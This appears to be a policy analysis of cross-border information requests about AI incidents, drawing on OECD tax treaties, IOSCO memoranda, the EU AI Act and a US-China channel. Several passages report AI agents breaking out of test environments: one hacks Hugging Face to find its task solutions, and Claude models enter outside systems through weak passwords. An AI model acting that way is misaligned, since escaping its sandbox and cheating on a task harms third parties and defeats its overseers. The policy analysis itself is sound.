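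In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto argues that states should draw on the Vienna Document for rules on military AI. The Document's 48-hour limit would also suit the first questions after a civilian AI incident. If an American developer's agent were inside an Australian government system, Australia would need to know at once whether the developer recognised the agent and had shut it down, and which engineer Australian officials could call. These answers would not reveal model details. The logs and an explanation of which safeguard failed would take longer. Ten days would be more realistic for those than the five in the AI treaty draft that borrows from Article IX.

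A rushed first answer will sometimes be wrong, as one about the Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police could have been. The requested state should therefore have to say what it has checked and correct its answer if the developer later finds something different.

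## How tax and securities regulators obtain company information abroad

Many tax treaties expressly oblige a government to make a private company answer another state's question, which none of the clauses described so far does. Tax authorities rely on these treaties thousands of times a year. The treaties follow Article 26 of the Model Tax Convention, a template for bilateral agreements published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Securities regulators have a parallel system through the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO). It is not legally binding, but a regulator can join only if it already has the power to get the information.

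### Foreseeable relevance and fishing expeditions

Under Article 26, two tax authorities must exchange information that is "foreseeably relevant" to applying their treaty or enforcing either state's tax laws. The OECD (2012) explains in its commentary that this requires only a reasonable possibility, at the time of the request, that the information will be relevant, even if it later proves useless. Once the requesting state has explained why the information is relevant, the requested state may not refuse because it disagrees with that explanation, although it can ask for clarification if new facts cast doubt on it.

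The test excludes fishing expeditions, which the OECD defines as "speculative requests that have no apparent nexus to an open inquiry or investigation". In one of its examples, a tax authority investigating a taxpayer has signs that he keeps undeclared money at a foreign bank, possibly in his relatives' names. It may ask about his accounts there and those of his wife and children, but not for the name and balance of every account holder from his country just because the bank has many foreign customers.

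A state can request information about people it cannot name. If its investigators find foreign credit cards whose use suggests that the holders live in that state, it can send the card numbers and ask for the holders' names. To ask about an unnamed group, the state must describe the group in detail and give a clear factual basis for believing that its members broke a particular law.

If Australia found traces of an unknown AI agent in a government system, it could use a similar clause to send the United States the times and network addresses from its logs and ask which developer ran the agent. Asking for every incident report that American developers wrote last year, on the ground that agents often misbehave, would be a fishing expedition.

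The test is less suitable for preventing harm. A tax authority usually asks about something that has already happened, but a state worried about the security of a developer's weights may have no incident to investigate. Its questions would fail the test unless the AI treaty counted assessing a specific risk as an inquiry.

The foreseeable relevance test also does little to stop a dishonest request. Russia said its police needed evidence from Western laboratories for their inquiry into Alexei Navalny's poisoning, and that claim would probably have met the test. However, the OECD lets a state refuse on public-policy grounds in extreme cases, such as a tax investigation motivated by political persecution.

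### One request from start to finish

In another of the OECD's examples, the tax authority of State A suspects that three managers of a local company secretly own its foreign parent, Company B. If they do, they owe tax on the dividends it receives. A former employee has reported them, and they deny it. A request would go roughly as follows:

1. State A tries every means it has at home to find out who owns Company B.
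2. Its competent authority, the office responsible for these exchanges, writes to its counterpart in State B. It explains the suspicion and asks whether the managers own Company B, directly or through others.
3. State B's authority checks that the request is foreseeably relevant and asks State A about anything unclear.
4. It searches its own files. If the answer is there, it should reply within two months of receiving the request.
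5. If not, it orders Company B to produce the ownership records, and has six months to reply. Some countries must notify the company or the taxpayer before sending the information abroad, but they should make exceptions when a warning could ruin the investigation.
6. Company B complies or goes to court. A delay caused by litigation does not put State B in breach of the deadline.
7. State B's authority removes any trade secrets and sends the rest to State A, which can use it to tax the managers.

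The two deadlines come from an optional paragraph, and the two authorities can agree on different ones. The Global Forum, the body that reviews how tax authorities exchange information, also expects any authority that cannot answer within 90 days to immediately explain why.

Step 5 depends on paragraph 4 of Article 26, which requires State B to use its powers to gather information even if it has no tax interest of its own in Company B, and even if it is too late to audit the company for its own purposes. Under a clause like this, an American official could not tell Australia that an intrusion into an Australian portal was no concern of any US agency.

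But State B does not have to go beyond its own law, so the duty has little effect if that law gives it no relevant powers. The OECD offers an alternative paragraph 4 that requires each state to give its authority sufficient powers, by legislation if necessary. An AI treaty would need this version because of the gaps in US law.

### What the receiving state may do with the answer

State A must keep the information as secret as tax information it collects at home. It can share the information only with people and bodies concerned with taxes, including courts, which may disclose it in public hearings. Freedom of information laws do not override this rule, and State A may not pass the information to a third country unless the treaty expressly allows it. State A can use the information for another purpose, such as a money-laundering case, only if both states' laws permit that use and State B's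 authority agrees. The request letter must also be kept secret. If State A breaks the rules, State B may suspend its help until it gets proper assurances.

The OECD's *Update to the Commentary on Article 26* (2024) clarified that State A can use the information in other people's tax affairs without asking State B again. It also clarified that notes and statistics based on the information remain secret too, unless they identify no taxpayer and both states conclude, after consulting, that disclosure would not harm tax administration.

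Under an AI safety treaty, Australia could, with Washington's permission, publish a general warning about a type of control failure without identifying the developer. But developers might be less frank if Australia could also use one developer's answer to investigate another, so the treaty could reasonably limit that use.

Article 26 lets a state refuse to disclose trade secrets, but the OECD interprets the term narrowly. The information must have considerable economic importance and practical value to someone else, and its unauthorised use must be able to cause serious damage. Ordinary financial records do not normally qualify. If purchase records would reveal a product's formula, the requested state should remove the formula and send the rest. Under this approach, Britain could not have used a single argument about commercial confidentiality to withhold all 14 kinds of Sellafield data from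 Ireland.

The OECD also advises the requested state to consider, before refusing, whether the receiving state's secrecy rules already prevent the damage. This advice is sensible for tax offices that trust each other but suits rivals less well, because State B might never find out that the other side had misused an answer, and suspending help would not undo the damage. The OECD notes that trade secrecy questions do not arise in most tax exchanges, but they would arise often in exchanges about AI safeguards.

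### When the company refuses

In 2014, while examining a French company called Cofima, the French tax administration asked Luxembourg for information about Cofima's parent, Berlioz Investment Fund. Berlioz supplied everything except the names and addresses of its members and the size of their holdings, which it considered irrelevant to the French investigation. Luxembourg fined it €250,000. A Luxembourg tribunal reduced the fine to €150,000 but would not examine whether the order to supply the information was lawful, because national law did not allow a company to have such an order annulled.

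The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The courts of one Member State may review the legality of requests* (2017) summarises its ruling of 16 May 2017 on Berlioz, a company fined in Luxembourg for disobeying an order to supply information requested by the French tax authorities. The Court held that a company challenging such a fine must be able to challenge the order itself. The Luxembourg authorities had to check that the information had some foreseeable relevance, as well as that the French paperwork was in order. But a Luxembourg court could reject the request only if the request lacked adequate reasons or the information was "manifestly" irrelevant. The judges had to see the French request, while Berlioz was entitled to know only whom the French were investigating and for what tax purpose, unless the judges decided that a fair hearing required more.

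This is a reasonable compromise, because the company gets a hearing before a judge but cannot use it to challenge the whole foreign investigation. It still takes time. The Court ruled more than two years after the French request, and the case then had to go back to the Luxembourg courts.

Berlioz could challenge the order only after disobeying it and risking a fine, which Mondaq's *CJEU Delivers New Landmark Ruling* calls an indirect remedy. In October 2020, in another Luxembourg case, the Court held that a company ordered to supply information must also be able to challenge the order directly. But a state could deny a direct challenge to the taxpayer under investigation, who can contest the resulting tax bill. The Court also accepted a request for contracts and invoices that the requesting state could not identify individually, because the state had linked them to a particular taxpayer,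 period and subject. In 2021 the Court accepted that a request could cover a limited group of unnamed people if the requesting state explained why it reasonably suspected them of breaking a specific obligation.

An AI developer would have more reason than Berlioz to go to court, because its answer might contain model details or expose it to lawsuits. A court challenge could delay the whole answer, so a treaty could require developers to provide urgent facts at once, such as whether they have shut down an agent, and allow challenges only to the rest.

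### The securities regulators' entry test

A trader in one country can use secret information to buy shares in another through a broker in a third. Securities regulators therefore agreed, in IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2002), on a common way to help each other investigate such cases.

A regulator sends a written request describing the facts, the law that someone may have broken and how the information would help. The regulator that receives the request provides what it has on file. It also compels banks, brokers and others to produce documents, and questions anyone who may have relevant information. If local law permits, an official from the requesting regulator can attend the interview. In urgent cases, the requesting regulator can make the request by telephone and confirm it in writing. The memorandum sets no deadline for a reply, but the requesting regulator gives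 its desired reply date on the request form.

A regulator cannot refuse a request just because the conduct would be legal in its own country. This rule would be valuable for AI, where one state may regulate something that another has not yet addressed. A regulator may refuse if helping would break domestic law, if the request does not follow the memorandum, or if its own country is already prosecuting the same people over the same facts or has already punished them. It may also refuse on grounds of "public interest or essential national interest", which is about as open-ended as the security exception in TRIPS. A regulator that refuses must give reasons and consult the requesting regulator.

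The requesting regulator must keep the answer confidential but can use it for the purpose stated in its request and for closely related enforcement, including public proceedings and criminal prosecutions. The memorandum gives companies no right to challenge a request, so a company would have to rely on national law or, as Berlioz did, on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

To join, a regulator must answer a questionnaire and attach the relevant laws. It must show that it, or another public body in its country, can:

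- obtain bank and brokerage records detailed enough to reconstruct a trade, and find out who controls a company;
- take or compel a statement from a witness;
- give all this to a foreign regulator, even if it has no interest of its own in the case.

The applicant must also disclose any secrecy laws that could stand in the way. Specialists from other regulators check the answers, and IOSCO's senior officials decide whether to admit it. A regulator that lacks the powers cannot sign, but IOSCO can list it among members that have promised to seek them.

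South Korea and Uruguay were on that list until they closed the gaps in their regulators' powers, according to an IOSCO announcement reproduced by DerivSource. They may have had other reasons to change their laws, but they could see from the list exactly what was missing. By contrast, a state can ratify a treaty like OSPAR and then discover when the first request arrives that its officials cannot or will not answer.

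But stricter requirements can reduce participation. IOSCO's enhanced memorandum of 2017 adds powers to obtain audit papers, telephone records and internet records, and to compel people to attend interviews (*IOSCO EMMOU*, from Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission). Only 30 regulators had signed it by May 2025 (*SC Signs IOSCO's Enhanced Multilateral MOU*, from the Securities Commission Malaysia). IOSCO set up a working group to find out why applications were slower than expected. An AI agreement could likewise start with a modest requirement, such as the power to demand incident reports, and add logs and interviews later.

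### How often the systems produce an answer

The OECD's *Outcomes and aggregate results* (2026) covers the 39 jurisdictions whose tax exchanges the Global Forum has examined in its current round of monitoring. The securities figures come from IOSCO's *Annual Report* for 2024, except the number of signatories, which comes from its February work programme (IOSCO, 2026).

| | Tax | Securities |
|---|---|---|
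| Participants | 172 Global Forum members | 131 signatories |
| Use | 18,493 requests received by 39 jurisdictions in 2023 and 2024 | 6,359 exchanges in 2024, up from 526 in 2006 |
| Speed | 70% answered within 90 days, and a further 14% within six months | No figures in the report's chapter on cooperation |
| Review | 217 recommendations: 69 addressed, 111 in progress, 29 not addressed, 8 no longer material | 130 of 157 eligible members had passed the entry test by the end of 2024 |

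Belize's regulator has since signed the securities memorandum, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Concludes 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026).

In the tax system, about one request in six took more than six months or received no answer. When the 39 jurisdictions missed the 90-day mark, they gave the requesting side a status update in 74% of cases. The TRIPS right to request information has a much worse record, though most tax requests are probably routine questions about one person or company. IOSCO's count of exchanges is weaker evidence because it does not show how many requests failed.

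The Global Forum's full peer reviews give each jurisdiction an overall rating, from compliant to non-compliant. In its monitoring since 2025, the Forum follows up on the recommendations from those reviews and asks tax authorities what their partners are like to deal with. Of the 405 comments they submitted on 39 jurisdictions, 70% were positive, 13% raised a problem and 17% reported no exchanges. The positive share probably overstates how well the system works, because authorities may be polite about partners whose help they will need again.

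The complaints are more informative. After one, the Global Forum recommended that Ireland supply information once the requesting state has explained its possible relevance. The OECD's test is meant to stop the requested state from second-guessing that explanation. Other complaints showed that Andorra, Bermuda and the Cayman Islands had become slower to answer requests since their last reviews. The United States must submit a timetable by 31 March 2027 for carrying out an overdue recommendation. None of this forces a government to act, but it creates a public record of which governments are falling short.

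### What would hold between rivals

Tax authorities gain from answering each other's requests because they also need answers to their own. The 39 jurisdictions sent 19,921 requests in the same two years, slightly more than they received. Developing countries sent 4,659 in 2024, 43% more than the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *OECD Sees 43% Jump in Developing Countries’ Tax Info Requests* (2026). RegFollower, a tax news service, puts the extra revenue from transparency measures at about €135 billion, though that figure includes revenue from automatic exchanges as well as requests.

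Shared interest does not fully explain this cooperation. Some financial centres profited from secrecy, and many agreed to exchange information only after the G20 governments threatened sanctions in 2009. No group of states could easily put similar pressure on the United States or China over AI.

The United States and China share an interest in tracing an AI agent that has escaped its operator's control, or a criminal using a model to attack banks in both countries. They have much less interest in explaining how their best models work. A tax office reveals nothing as sensitive when it identifies the owner of a bank account.

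Reciprocity could hinder an AI agreement. Under Article 26, a state does not have to supply information that the requesting state could not obtain under its own law. If the United States could not compel OpenAI to hand over its logs, China could refuse to obtain similar logs from a Chinese developer. Both governments would learn only as much as the weaker one's powers allowed. The OECD recognises that states with very different systems may exchange almost nothing, and suggests that they broaden their agreement. But reciprocity need not exclude countries without leading developers. Australia, for example, would only have to show that it could obtain such information if another state asked.

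Peer review depends on having many participants. If only the United States and China exchanged information, each could call the other's answers inadequate, and other states would have received no answers to compare. In a wider agreement, Australia, Japan and others could report on the answers they had received from both. Both governments would have to accept criticism from smaller states, but they would not need to trust each other.

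Domestic powers to collect information depend least on good relations between countries. A government that can question its own developers benefits even if no foreign state ever sends a request, and the EU already has this power. IOSCO (2025) found that regulators made little use of existing channels for crypto-assets, for which many countries were still developing rules. The same would probably happen with AI if governments agreed on a channel before they had information to share. But strict entry requirements would exclude the United States for now, so an AI agreement would need something like IOSCO's list of members that have promised to change their laws.

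Even adequate powers do not guarantee an answer. The American and Chinese securities regulators have both signed IOSCO's memorandum, yet for years China cited state secrecy to keep American inspectors from examining the audit papers of Chinese companies listed in New York. It granted access in 2022 under a separate agreement, after Congress threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges. An AI agreement could similarly let a state restrict sales of a model if the developer's government refuses to answer a serious safety question. This would work only for developers that want to sell there, and the threat could provoke retaliation.

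## The European Commission's first information requests to AI developers

A developer that sells a general-purpose AI model in the European Union must answer the European Commission's questions about it, wherever the developer is based. The Commission, the EU's executive arm, has been able to enforce this duty under the AI Act since 2 August 2026. That month it sent questions to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into outside organisations, and both companies replied.

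The Commission did not need another government's help to question the developers, so it avoided the weak step in a treaty request, where the requested state has to get the answer from its own developer. But the Commission can ask only about compliance with EU law, and lawyers dispute whether that law covers the tests from which the agents escaped.

### What the Commission can demand

A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT. Any company that puts such a model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 of the Act also requires developers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission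 could enforce them. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that developers of models already on the market when the duties began generally have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, prefers to begin informally. The Commission's question-and-answer page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the first tool of choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough. In March 2026, before those powers existed, an official complained that some smaller developers had been forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant to share information, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (2026).

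| Power | When the Commission can use it | What it can require |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91: request for information | It needs the information to assess compliance, or its scientific panel makes a justified request | Documents and written answers |
| Article 92: evaluation | The answers are insufficient, or the panel warns of a systemic risk | Access to the model |
| Article 93: measures | It finds a breach or a serious systemic risk | Safeguards, or the model's withdrawal from the EU market |
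| Article 101: fines | The developer breaks the rules intentionally or negligently | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request the documents a developer has to keep and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance, even if it does not suspect a breach. Its letter must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act does not fix the number of days. A developer can ask for an extension before the deadline passes if it gives reasons.

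Article 91 gives developers no ground for refusing a request, even to protect trade secrets. They must hand the information over and rely on Article 78, which obliges the Commission to request only what is strictly necessary, keep trade secrets and source code confidential, and delete data it no longer needs. TRIPS, by contrast, lets the requested state withhold confidential material. The Commission's arrangement works only if developers trust its computers and staff, or have no choice but to comply.

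An evaluation under Article 92 can reveal much more than a written answer. The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allow the Commission to demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, up to the level of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators did. Outside experts may carry out the evaluation, but the Commission must first check their security arrangements and any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

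Under Article 101, the maximum fine for leaving a request unanswered is 3% of turnover or €15 million, the same as for the other breaches it lists. A legal commentary on Mondaq gives these figures, but *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) incorrectly gives 1% or €7.5 million. Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

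### Must a developer answer a "simple request"?

The letters of August 2026 were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office. The letters' title has caused confusion because "simple request" is a technical term elsewhere in EU law. In a competition case, a company may ignore a simple request and must reply only to a request made by formal decision.

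The AI Act contains a similar distinction for AI systems, the products built on models. Mondaq explains that when the AI Office directly supervises such a system under Article 75, the company does not have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for giving a false answer. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* also applies the distinction to the questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, and adds that the form of those letters is not public.

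For models, Article 91 provides for only one kind of request, and the developer or its representative "shall supply the information requested". A developer must therefore answer even if the Commission calls the request simple. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that companies are legally bound to reply. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, had said that requests would "become mandatory" from August, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of european commissions ai office work on*.

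Article 91 slightly supports the opposite view, that companies may ignore the letter, because it requires the letter to warn about fines for a bad answer but not for silence. Article 101 removes the doubt by making failure to comply with the request punishable. Still, according to Euractiv, the next step after silence would be a second request, and a fine would be possible only after that.

### The letters of August 2026

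Mätzler dates the first letters to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The later date cannot be right, because Euractiv and Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) both reported the letters on 26 August. Mondaq's date probably comes from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen that weekend, which AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quotes.

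Reports also differ on which companies received which questions. Euractiv and Mondaq report that more than 30 companies received letters about copyright alone. But Virkkunen said in October that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety and about 20 had received questions about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as giving a total of more than 30 for both subjects, which fits Virkkunen's figures.

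The safety letters asked developers:

- how they protect their models, physically and digitally, against theft by people or by an AI;
- whether models run in environments they cannot break out of;
- how much access outside evaluators get, and what the developer does with outside safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

All of this information concerns safety measures, and a developer could provide most of it without revealing model details. The Commission also sent guidance on carrying out external evaluations, which should make the answers easier to compare.

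The copyright letters went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not replied to informal questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers received no safety questions because they had already been talking closely with the Commission.

The Commission at first refused to name any recipients. On 9 October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. Each letter had to contain a deadline, but press reports do not give one. According to *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, a Reuters interview carried by Dunya News, she was assessing the responses by then, 46 days after the first letters. It is not known how many companies had replied, or how fully.

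The Commission sent similar questions to about ten developers, which made each letter less accusatory, as in the nuclear safety reviews. The comparison is limited because nuclear regulators cannot fine each other over the answers. AFP describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, and a developer's lawyers will read them that way. In competition cases, the EU courts have held that a company must provide facts and documents but need not admit an infringement. The same rule would probably apply here, so the Commission can expect developers to describe what happened frankly but be guarded about who was at fault.

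### Agents outside their test environments

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Hardwareluxx reports that an agent found an unknown flaw in a server that stored software packages for the test and used it to reach the internet. The agent then broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, to look for the solutions to its tasks. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the attack and found that its customers' other models and data were unaffected.

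Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured a supposedly simulated environment, leaving it connected to the real internet, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. The models got in through weak passwords and poorly protected services, without needing a new vulnerability.

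OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the AI agent hacks before they told the public. At the end of July, an official said the companies would supply more information and the Commission would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally", according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission gained the power to do so two days later.

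The AI Office sent formal requests after judging that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). These accounts do not explain what was missing, but the questions give some idea. KultureGeek reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which of them had affected European companies, and how OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their risk assessments since.

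A company that volunteers an account decides which incidents to include. It has little reason to give a complete count or to explain the errors in its earlier risk assessment. In a formal request, the Commission asks for both, and it can fine the company for an incomplete answer.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the questions about the incidents to October, and KultureGeek reports that each company received two requests. The Commission therefore most likely sent each company a general safety letter in August and, in October, a letter about the break-ins. KultureGeek, the only source that dates the replies, says the Commission received them on 24 November. If that is right, the companies answered the October questions in at most 54 days, less time than China took to refuse the EU's request under TRIPS.

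The replies may not have settled the matter. On 4 December Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it is assessing the replies.

Proceedings would give each company more protection. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written defence of up to 50 pages. The company could see the documents behind the findings, with other companies' secrets blacked out. Outside lawyers and experts could read more if they agreed not to share it with the company, under terms similar to those Ireland's lawyers accepted for the Sellafield reports. In an urgent case, the Commission could keep a model off the market before opening proceedings.

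### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the break-ins are outside the Act because they happened during tests. An escaped agent may well have broken computer-crime laws, but on this view the AI Office has no rule of its own to enforce. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since developers must be able to run a model in a laboratory to find out whether it is dangerous.

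A Commission official quoted by the Italian technology site Punto Informatico accepts part of this argument. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official believes happened with Hugging Face.

That position is attractive as policy, but the Act's text gives it little support. The exclusion depends on what the company was doing and when, and does not mention effects. It does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory to gather data. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents reached Hugging Face and the other organisations by accident, so neither company was running such a trial on them.

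Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. It requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks that may come from *developing* a model, as well as from selling and using it. Bloomberg's sources describe a similar theory, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Virkkunen also told Reuters that the Act covers a model's entire life cycle.

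The companies could reply that Article 55 applies to a model only once it is on the market. The Commission could then look back at how the developer had tested that model, but could not ask about one that never reached the market. This reading seems the most plausible because it gives some effect to both the exclusion and the word "development". The outcome would then depend on which models were involved in the break-ins and whether the companies ever put them on the EU market.

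The timing may also cause argument, because OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face more than three weeks before the Commission could enforce the rules. The duties themselves had applied for almost a year by then. The procedural rules allow a fine within five years of the conduct and do not mention conduct before August 2026.

Most of the August questions do not depend on this dispute, since they also concern models already on sale. Both companies answered the October questions while the legal point was still open. Answering did not concede that the Act applies, and refusing to explain a break-in would have looked bad. The Commission may therefore have obtained information about matters on which it has no power to impose a fine.

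### Market access in place of a treaty

The Commission questioned foreign companies rather than the governments of the United States or China. It can make the companies answer because they want to sell in the EU. Developers based elsewhere have to appoint a representative in the EU, which gives the Commission someone within its jurisdiction to deal with. If a developer refused to cooperate, the Commission could fine it and, in a serious case, restrict the sale of its model. The EU created this arrangement through its own legislation, without the consent from the developers' home governments that a treaty would need.

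The Commission has already put the same questions to American and Chinese developers. An agreement letting Washington and Beijing request information from each other would have to overcome a good deal of mistrust to achieve that. But the Commission's power depends on a developer's interest in the European market. A company could sell its older models in the EU and release its strongest one only at home, or use that model only internally. In either case, the Commission's powers would be weakest over the model that most worries other states.

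Article 91 applies to companies, so the Commission also gets only part of the information a state might want. It can ask OpenAI which safeguard failed, but not whether a US agency opened an inquiry or what that agency found. Getting enforcement information from another government would still require a treaty or that government's goodwill.

Smaller states could copy the EU's law, but their smaller markets would give them less leverage over developers. If Australia threatened to ban a model unless the developer gave it access to the weights, the developer might leave the Australian market. A treaty right to request information would therefore be more useful to Australia than to the EU, provided that the developer's home government could compel an answer.

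The developers' home governments may also object. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic to increase the tension. Under a treaty, the United States would at least have agreed in advance to the kinds of questions its companies could be asked, and would have the right to ask about European developers such as Mistral.

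The Commission still has to judge whether the answers are true. Christoph describes the unit that supervises the most advanced models as small, and its pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. The AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from businesses that build on the models. These channels could help more than extra staff, because an employee may know of an incident that the company left out of its answer.

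### Could the Commission pass an answer to Australia?

Suppose OpenAI's reply to the Commission describes a failed control that would also explain how its agents got into the Australian government portal, and Australia asks the Commission for a copy of the reply.

The AI Act gives Australia no right to the answer, but it gives the Commission some freedom to share it. Article 78, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU where this is necessary and in accordance with international and trade agreements. The country must already be party to an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. So the Commission could lawfully pass on the answer only if Australia had such an arrangement and the request came from a regulator. Australia's foreign ministry or an intelligence agency would probably not qualify.

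The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea belong to an international network that is developing shared methods for evaluating AI models, and Christoph hopes that other regulators will be able to build on what the EU learns. But the Commission would need a written promise to protect developers' secrets, which an agreement on how to test models does not contain.

Even without an arrangement, the Commission could tell Australia that a certain type of control had failed and how to recognise the signs, because Article 78 leaves room for warnings and cross-border cooperation. If it had opened proceedings, the Commission could also require OpenAI to produce a version of its answer that leaves out business secrets and briefly describes each passage removed, which might well be all that Australia needs.

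Australia could not use the Commission to put new questions to OpenAI. Under Article 91, the information the Commission requests must be necessary for assessing compliance with EU law. The Commission could therefore ask about the Australian portal if the intrusion helped to show whether OpenAI controls its agents properly, but not just because Australia wanted to know. A tax authority has to collect information for a treaty partner even when it does not need that information itself.

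A developer that expects the Commission to share its answer with several governments will write it more cautiously. A sharing arrangement could limit this by adopting the restrictions that tax treaties place on using information and passing it on. It could also require the Commission to tell the developer before sharing an answer, except in an emergency.

Such an arrangement might be as useful to the United States as to Australia. US federal agencies mostly cannot compel OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, to explain an incident, but the Commission can. The US government could therefore end up asking the Commission for information that OpenAI had given it.

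## The incident channel between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The published commitment is one sentence long, and American officials have since described the channel as a way to give warnings. If an American developer's AI agent broke into a Chinese network, China could call the United States, but nothing the two governments have published would require the United States to explain what happened.

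### From New York to Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and China's foreign ministry then confirmed plans for a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and announced that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The proposal left out American export controls on chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

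Xi's state visit to Washington ended five days later with two parallel texts, one American and one Chinese. The American text is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). As quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), it announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and an agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists the same commitments seventh of eight and differs little except in using "AI" instead of "SI".

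Both texts are press statements promising a channel that did not yet exist. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

Bessent gave the fullest description on 10 November, in a speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel would let the two sides alert each other directly to serious incidents. He expected them to use the separate dialogue to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

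Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to stay under human control, but it does not mention the channel. The next day Trump announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, though no written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

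Neither government appears to have published terms for the channel since. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December in Miami (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

### The six questions, with few answers

The six questions from the opening section show how little the governments have settled in public.

| Question | Published terms | Left open |
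|---|---|---|
| Who may ask? | No right to ask; either side can presumably use the channel | Which office answers at each end |
| What triggers a duty? | An "incident", which Bessent limits to serious ones | What counts as an incident, and who decides |
| What is the subject? | The incident | Whether it includes failed safeguards, investigations or orders to the developer |
| How soon? | No deadline | Whether a warning must come within hours or weeks |
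| What may a state withhold? | No grounds for refusal | Whether a warning has any minimum content |
| What follows silence? | Nothing | Whether anyone would even record it |

At most, these terms describe a duty to warn. The word "communication" is broad enough to cover a question, and officials had also discussed sharing information on AI risks before the summit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. But if either country refused to answer, it would not have to argue around a clause expressly allowing requests, as China had to when it refused to answer the EU under TRIPS.

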